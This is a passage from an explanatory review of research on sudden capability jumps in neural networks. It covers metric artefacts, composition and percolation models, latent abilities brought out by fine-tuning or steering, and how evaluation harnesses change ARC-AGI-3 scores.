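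In an essay on Windows on Theory, Barak accepts that changing the metric can remove a jump but argues that not all emergent abilities are mirages. He compares a model to an athlete whose jumps get steadily higher with training but whose chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle goes up sharply. Many reasoning tasks are like the hurdle because one wrong step can make the later steps wrong. He adds that nobody may know how to divide a task into simpler parts before a model has solved it, so even an accurate forecast of a model's loss might not reveal which new tasks it will be able to do.

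A jump in the final score can also matter in practice. Someone who needs a working program may have no use for one that is 95% correct, so for that person the ability appears when the whole program works. This is compatible with the mirage argument, since Schaeffer and colleagues say the best metric arguably depends on what people want. A smooth measure is better for studying how the network changes, but an all-or-nothing one may be better for deciding whether the network is useful.

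Other replies report jumps under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This is evidence that a scoring threshold is not the whole explanation. But the results are plotted against loss, which falls more and more slowly during training, so a rise that looks sudden on the plot can take up much of a run. The result is better evidence that improvement starts at a definite point than that it happens quickly.

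*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, and the runs of their addition models still fell into separate groups of successes and failures.

The most direct evidence against these explanations comes from the Pythia models studied by Baherwani and colleagues, where the probability of the correct next token jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. Probability is continuous and the answer was a single token, so neither a scoring threshold nor a product of several steps can explain the jump. But probability can still distort how progress appears, because it follows an S-curve if the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) rise at a constant rate, as in a Bayesian phase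 transition.

That distortion could explain a jump only near the start of training. Suppose the probability rose from 1% to 60% between two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, an increase of 5 in the log-odds. Guessing at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives log-odds of about −10.8. At a constant rate of 5 per 1,000 steps, the model would go from guessing to 60% in about 2,200 steps of a 143,000-step run. If the jump came much later, the log-odds must have started rising faster, so the model itself changed quickly on this prompt. The evidence is limited to simple skills in small models.

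### Combining shape, colour and size

Composition might also be part of the mechanism behind a jump. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. The model had to draw objects with a given shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). It trained on large red circles and on the three kinds of object that differ from them in one property. The hardest test was to draw small blue triangles, which differ from every training object in at least two properties.

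The researchers trained three classifiers to estimate the probabilities that an image had the right shape, colour and size, then multiplied them. The model got rough shapes and sizes right by the 4th pass through the data, but still drew most objects in red at the 10th. It began to draw blue versions of the easier new objects around the 20th pass and blue versions of small triangles around the 40th. The product of the three probabilities for small blue triangles then rose suddenly, while the average of the three seemed to improve smoothly.

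Okawa and colleagues' results suggest that the late change in colour caused the jump. They attribute it to multiplication, since a low score on any one property keeps the product low. But once shape and size are nearly always right, the product is roughly the probability of the right colour. If that probability rises from 10% to 90%, the product does too, while the average rises only from 70% to 97%. The average looks smooth because it includes the two properties the model has already learned. Multiplication doesn't explain why the model learned to change the colour so late or so quickly.

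They also give a simple mathematical model. Each of *n* basic abilities has a probability *p* of being learned at each step, independently of the others, and the network never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*.

This model is the same as the earlier case in which errors shrink exponentially. If *p* is 0.01, a single ability takes 10 steps to reach a probability of 10% and another 219 to reach 90%. Ten abilities together take 157 steps to reach 10% and another 296 to reach 90%. Adding abilities delays the rise without shortening it, so a moderate number of abilities doesn't produce a sudden gain in this model, although the curve would look steep if the steps were plotted on a logarithmic axis.

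The theory also assumes that a network can combine whatever abilities it has. In another of their experiments, one property value appeared in training only on triangles, and the diffusion model drew triangles even when the description specified a circle with that value. Further training on a missing combination generally didn't solve the problem. A more realistic test used photographs of faces described by gender, smile and hair colour. The order of learning mostly matched the theory, but the network learned one new combination before those in its training data.

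*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) argues that earlier experiments with single objects and continuously varying attributes covered the possible combinations unusually densely. When it held more combinations out of training, the model did worse on them, especially on those involving spatial relations. The multiplicative formula can't account for this, because it includes the number of abilities but not the number of combinations in the training data.

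### When separate facts join up

The number of combinations matters in the percolation model of Lubana and colleagues. Percolation theory studies when scattered links join into one large cluster. Suppose a language model's training text mentions a man walking, a stoic man, a lawyer walking and a telephone ringing. "Lawyer" and "stoic" never appear together, but they are connected through "walking" and "man", because lawyers and men both walk and men can be stoic. The language model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic, whereas no such chain connects "lawyer" to "ringing".

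If links appear at random, the percolation threshold is the link probability above which one cluster contains a sizeable share of the whole graph. Let there be *E* entities, such as "lawyer", and *K* properties, such as "stoic", and let each pair have a link with probability *p*. An entity then has about *Kp* properties, and each property belongs to about *Ep* entities. Going from an entity to its properties and on to other entities therefore reaches about *EKp*² entities. If this number is below 1, the chain of links soon ends. If it is above 1, the cluster can keep growing. The threshold is

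*p*_c = 1/√(*EK*),

which corresponds to about √(*EK*) links in total.

With 1,000 entities and 1,000 properties, there are a million possible pairs, and the threshold is about 1,000 links. The standard equation for large random graphs gives these values:

| Links in the data | Pairs seen directly | Nodes in the largest cluster | Pairs connected by a chain in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | close to 0% | close to 0% |
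| 1,200 | 0.12% | 31% | 10% |
| 1,500 | 0.15% | 58% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 80% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.3% | 94% | 88% |

With 2,000 links, the data contain only one pair in 500, but chains of links connect most of the other pairs. A network able to follow these chains could infer far more connections than its training data contain.

Crossing this threshold doesn't have to produce a sudden gain, though. If training reveals links at a constant rate, the share of connected pairs takes about 1,200 links to reach 10% and another 1,900 to reach 90%. The cluster grows continuously from zero, so this is a second-order transition. A larger graph makes the start of the rise more precise but doesn't make the rise steeper.

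### The test on an invented language

Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. Within a class, each entity was linked to 15% of the properties. The network had to produce valid sentences, put scrambled sentences in order, and write sentences containing given words. Every update used new sentences.

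They call a capability emergent only if several tasks improve nonlinearly together and the network learns a structure in the data that those tasks need. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) likewise argues for judging such claims by the structure responsible for the capability. In the artificial language, the network learned in three phases:

- It learned the grammar within about 100 updates.
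- At about 1,000 updates, its accuracy at matching subjects, verbs and objects rose from almost zero to almost 100%. It soon improved at unscrambling and at writing sentences with given words.
- Its accuracy at matching entities with descriptions stayed slightly above 10%, which is chance with ten classes. After roughly 10,000 updates it began to climb, and eventually reached 30% to 35%.

The researchers estimate that memorising the pairs in the training data would give at most about 20%, so the network was also accepting pairs it had never seen. The percolation model is meant to explain this third phase, but it is the least sudden of the three phases, since accuracy rose only in proportion to the logarithm of training time. The jump at 1,000 updates is much sharper, and its timing didn't depend on the number of descriptive properties.

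The best evidence for percolation is how the start of the third phase moved when the researchers varied the number of properties, *K*. If the number of entities stays fixed, the theory predicts a delay proportional to √*K*, so quadrupling *K* should double the delay. The researchers found this pattern for matching descriptions. For unscrambling sentences that contained descriptions, the delay grew as *K*^(3/2), so quadrupling *K* would make it eight times as long. They have no explanation for this. When they doubled the number of entities, the exponent stayed at 0.5 for matching descriptions but rose to nearly 2 for unscrambling.

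The theory predicts the start of the climb less well. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties, so its threshold is 0.25% of the possible pairs, while the full set of links covers 15%. A large cluster should therefore form after the network has seen only about one link in 60. With new sentences at every update, that probably happened long before update 10,000. The network may need to see each pair many times before it can use the link, but the theory doesn't predict how many.

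### Other thresholds in the data

*Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) found another threshold that depends on the training data. It trained transformers on fragments of longer chains of facts and tested whether they could connect the fragments. The transformers did poorly when the fragments were shorter than 0.3 times the depth of the full structure, and their accuracy approached 100% at 0.3. This resembles percolation, but the experiment varied the length of the fragments, not the number of random links, so it doesn't test the √(*EK*) formula. It also compared separate networks instead of following one through training.

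*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) found that diffusion models learned the rules of a simple grammar gradually, level by level. At first, their output was coherent only over short stretches, and these stretches got longer with more training or more data. The same pattern appeared in models trained on web text and photographs. A test that required long stretches of coherent output could show a late jump even though the coherent stretches had been growing steadily.

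*From Approximation to Emergence* generalises the percolation idea to the claim that a capability appears exactly when the regularities a model has learned form a large enough connected component. This is hard to test on ordinary text unless researchers can identify the regularities in advance and say which of them connect. The textbook also describes a threshold that doesn't involve percolation. In a mathematical model of linear attention, a network trained on too few different tasks memorises them, while one trained on enough can infer new tasks from examples in its input.

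Tasks that share a structure may not improve together. In the Pythia models, for example, the copying prompts started to work at different times. Baherwani and colleagues compared the attention heads that mattered most for each prompt in the models with 410 million parameters and found an average overlap of 23%, compared with 5% by chance. They suggest that the models may separately learn how to copy and when to copy.

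### Telling the cases apart

Partial credit removes the jump whether the metric alone created it or the task really needs several parts. The two cases differ in whether the parts are useful separately. When a network classifies ten unrelated digits, each correct answer is useful on its own, so a jump in how often it gets all ten right is an artefact of grouping them. A ten-step proof fails if one step is wrong, so a jump in how often the whole proof is correct reflects a real requirement of the task, even if the model improved smoothly at every step.

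Percolation depends on the structure the network has to learn. The point where it starts should still be visible when researchers use a continuous score, and should shift predictably when they change the number of entities or properties.

| Cause | Effect of partial credit | Each part tested separately | What moves the start of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of metric | jump disappears | improves smoothly, if there are parts | the cutoff or grouping |
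| Composite task | jump disappears | improves smoothly | the number of parts |
| Percolation | threshold remains | unseen pairs begin to work as clusters join | the number of entities and properties |
| One part changes suddenly | smaller jump remains | that part jumps | whatever delays that part |

The last row probably describes the blue triangles and the Pythia models better than the other three rows do. Composition can spread a sudden change in one part to the whole task, but the suddenness of that change needs another explanation, such as amplification between the weights that produce the part.

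The training method can determine whether the steps of the same ten-step problem amplify one another's learning. When a language model trains on worked solutions, each token has its own term in the loss, so the model can improve at step seven while it still fails at step three. The step accuracies then multiply only in the final score. When the model is rewarded only for the final answer, the accuracies also multiply in the gradient, so improvement at one step speeds up learning at the others.

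## Abilities already present but not yet usable

A model's score can jump even if its weights change very little, or not at all. One proposed explanation is a capability overhang, in which many of the model's skills improve steadily but are of little use until it gains one more skill or receives some missing input. All the other skills then become useful together.

### One skill that holds back many

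Suppose three tasks each require a different skill, and a model applies these skills successfully 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. All three tasks also require the model to follow long instructions, which it manages only 2% of the time. If these successes are independent, the model scores between 1% and 2% on each task. If its instruction-following then improves to 95%, the scores rise to about 48%, 67% and 86%.

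The size of the jump depends on how reliable the other skills already are. If they worked only 10% of the time when the shared skill improved, the scores would rise to just under 10%. The speed of the jump depends on how quickly the shared skill improves. If that skill takes half the training run to go from 2% to 95%, the scores rise just as slowly. An overhang therefore explains why a gain is large and affects many tasks, but not why it is quick.

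AI safety researchers have suggested several ways this could happen in advanced systems, though no one has observed such jumps. A model might acquire situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and how people train and use it, and then plan better in many areas. It might also find a better way to learn from low-quality data. The researchers compare an overhang to few-shot prompting, where a few worked examples in the prompt bring out a skill that the weights already support.

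The bottlenecks researchers have found are narrower. In the Pythia models Baherwani and colleagues studied, the last thing missing was the right attention patterns. The models had to learn these during training, so amplification could still explain the jump. A single shared bottleneck is unlikely, though, because different copying prompts started to work at different times.

### Steering an image model before prompts work

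Park, Okawa and colleagues (*Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, 2024) looked for hidden abilities by testing the same checkpoints in several ways. They trained a small diffusion model to draw large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which were not in its training data. Each request was a short list of numbers specifying colour and size, so the researchers could vary it precisely.

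They plotted the model's progress in what they call concept space, with one axis for accuracy on colour and another for accuracy on size. At first, a request for a small blue circle produced something close to one of the training classes. Then the path turned sharply towards the correct answer, although ordinary requests still gave wrong images. From about that point, two other methods worked:

- **Overprompting.** The researchers asked for a stronger blue than the one in the training data.
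- **Latent intervention.** They edited the internal vector that the model computes from the request, adding more of the component for "blue" and removing some of the component for "large".

In all five runs, both methods produced small blue circles from about 6,000 updates. Ordinary requests began to succeed nearly every time at about 8,000 updates in some runs, but never became that reliable in others. The gap was larger in a test on photographs of faces. Latent intervention began to produce women with hats at around 500,000 updates, while ordinary requests still failed to do so after 2 million.

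"Hidden ability" may overstate the overprompting result. A model that reacts too weakly to colour would also draw a blue circle when asked for an exaggerated blue, and the researchers counted the best result from five such requests. However, neither method worked well before the turn in concept space, so the model did change at that point.

The weights kept changing between updates 6,000 and 8,000, so the later jump in ordinary performance also happened during training. Park and colleagues suggest that the model was learning to connect requests to representations it already had. To test this, they inserted the part of the final network that processes requests into earlier checkpoints. In some runs, the earlier checkpoints then succeeded from about the same point in training as with the other two methods, but in others they didn't, so this part of the network was the bottleneck in some runs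 at most.

Park and colleagues see a similar gap in language models, which did poorly on several BIG-Bench tasks until other researchers prompted them to reason step by step. The prompting didn't change the models' weights.

### A thousand worked solutions

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but sometimes a very small amount has a large effect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 questions with worked solutions from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

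| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | With longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 maths problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 doctoral-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

The last column uses budget forcing, a method that changes only how the model generates text. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software adds the word "Wait" instead, so the model continues. On AIME, the increase from 50.0% to 56.7% is only two more problems solved. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) finds that adding "Wait" gives inconsistent results, because a model may switch back and forth between answers. The gain from fine-tuning is much better supported, especially on MATH500, where it is 43 more problems solved.

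Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the model had already learned to reason from the vast amount of text in pretraining, and that fine-tuning "just activates" this ability. Some of their results support this. Their automatic grading marked only 53.6% of the worked solutions used for training as correct, so the model may have learned how to work through problems more than any particular mathematics. A model trained on all 59,000 examples they collected solved only one more AIME problem than the model trained on the chosen 1,000.

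But the choice of examples mattered a lot. Another set of 1,000, chosen only to cover many subjects, left the AIME score at 26.7%. If the ability only needed activating, activating it evidently took particular examples. The worked solutions also came from a stronger model, so they could have taught something new, as such solutions seemed to do in Yue and colleagues' experiments. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) nevertheless treats the s1 result as revealing that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights, which is a stronger claim than the evidence allows.

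The smaller a change to a model's weights, the less new knowledge it can add. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, in a Qwen2.5 model with about 8 billion parameters. The model then solved 91% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. Twenty-six bytes can't hold a method for solving word problems, so nearly everything the model needed must already have been in its weights. Training on worked solutions took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same score.

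In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) got much of the benefit of full fine-tuning by adding trained vectors to a model's internal activations. The vector in the last layer worked mainly by making answers more likely to begin with words like "To" or "Step", which is close to what a good prompt does.

### What did the training add?

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested whether reasoning models learn new skills or only when to use old ones. They compared nine reasoning models with their base models. For each pair, they found 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step and trained one vector for each kind to bring it out in the base model.

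The base model then answered maths questions. Where it occasionally disagreed with the reasoning model about the next token, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to add. This closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models when the reasoning model had been trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% when it had been trained wholly or partly on another model's solutions.

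A base model with 32 billion parameters scored 61% on MATH500 by itself. It reached 82% with vectors and timing from a version trained by reinforcement learning, which itself scored 96%. With help from a version trained on another model's solutions, which itself scored 98%, the base model reached only 66%.

In the reinforcement learning cases, the researchers changed only about 5% to 12% of tokens, and random vectors made the base model worse. This is good evidence that the vectors brought out something useful in the base model. But the reasoning model still determined when to apply the vectors, so the base model couldn't have done as well on its own. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low figure for the other models might reflect a weakness of their method rather than new skills.

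Their results complicate the usual interpretation of s1, which was also trained on another model's solutions. But they didn't test s1, and its training set was much smaller than the 800,000 examples used to train the distilled models they studied. It may have needed fewer new skills, or none.

An ability can also be partly present before fine-tuning. The 2025 paper *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step. It found a direction in the base model's activations that caused backtracking when added to the fine-tuned model's activations, but not when added to the base model's. Fine-tuning apparently connected an existing signal to a new use.

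### Two harnesses, one set of weights

On the same day in September 2026, ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. The same weights produced both scores, so none of the gap is a gain from training. When fine-tuning raises a score, it is less clear how much the new weights contributed.

In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories (compaction). These two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score in OpenAI's tests. Without them, Sol had to work out the rules of each game again on every move.

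More computation alone doesn't explain the gap, since the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens on the cases that Astra solved in both harnesses. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter and only 35.2% in the Standard harness. At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so compaction may account for much of the difference. ARC Prize's comparison can't separate the effects of preserved reasoning and compaction because it changes both at once.

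The scoring rule also exaggerates the gap. *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, from The Decoder, explains that the score for each level is the square of the ratio of human actions to AI actions, capped at 100%. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score only 63%. Astra's 62.7% therefore doesn't mean it failed 37% of the games, and some of the improvement may be in efficiency.

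Comparing different models in different harnesses mixes the effects of training and software. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, so changes in the model account for about 55 points of the difference and the change of harness for the remaining 37.

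### Was the ability absent or unobserved?

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. By this definition, the s1 result alone doesn't establish a latent ability, because s1 needed training. How an ability is classified also depends on how hard researchers search, since one that seems absent may turn out to be latent if someone finds a better prompt.

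A prompt or tool can also supply the ability it seems to reveal. A prompt that includes the answer lets almost any model give it, but doesn't reveal a hidden ability to solve the problem. Similarly, The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness for ARC-AGI-3, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, so much of the skill was evidently in the harness.

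François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes a similar distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rejects harnesses that contain knowledge about the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Preserved reasoning and compaction meet that standard because they contain nothing about the games. Astra could already infer the rules and plan its moves, and the Provider Adapter removed the need to write good enough notes. This fits the idea of a bottleneck skill well, except that the model never had to learn the missing skill because the software bypassed it.

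Other harnesses are harder to classify. *Schema* (2026) gets high scores with a harness that helps a model build and revise a working model of each game, and concludes that frontier models don't lack the ability to understand unfamiliar environments. But its harness also checks revisions. In one example without that check, a revision improved predictions for the current level while its agreement with earlier observations fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. The check contains no solution to any game, but it does part of a careful player's reasoning, so crediting the high scores to the model and the harness together is more accurate.

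The source of an ability determines whether its sudden appearance is a counterexample to valley-finding and amplification. If the weights already supported the ability, the new prompt only revealed it, and the jump doesn't show whether the account is right about how training produced it. If a tool supplied the ability, the combined system gained it without any training. That would refute the claim that every sudden gain in an AI system comes from feedback between weights, but not the narrower claim that sudden gains during training do.

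The checkpoint test for drops in the learning rate would also show how a latent ability developed. Researchers would give every saved checkpoint the better prompt or harness, or fine-tune each one on the same thousand examples. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned only a finished model, and ARC Prize tested only one version of Astra, so neither result shows whether the ability developed gradually or suddenly. Park and colleagues did test successive checkpoints of an image model. Better elicitation revealed its hidden ability about 2,000 updates earlier, but the ability still appeared suddenly.
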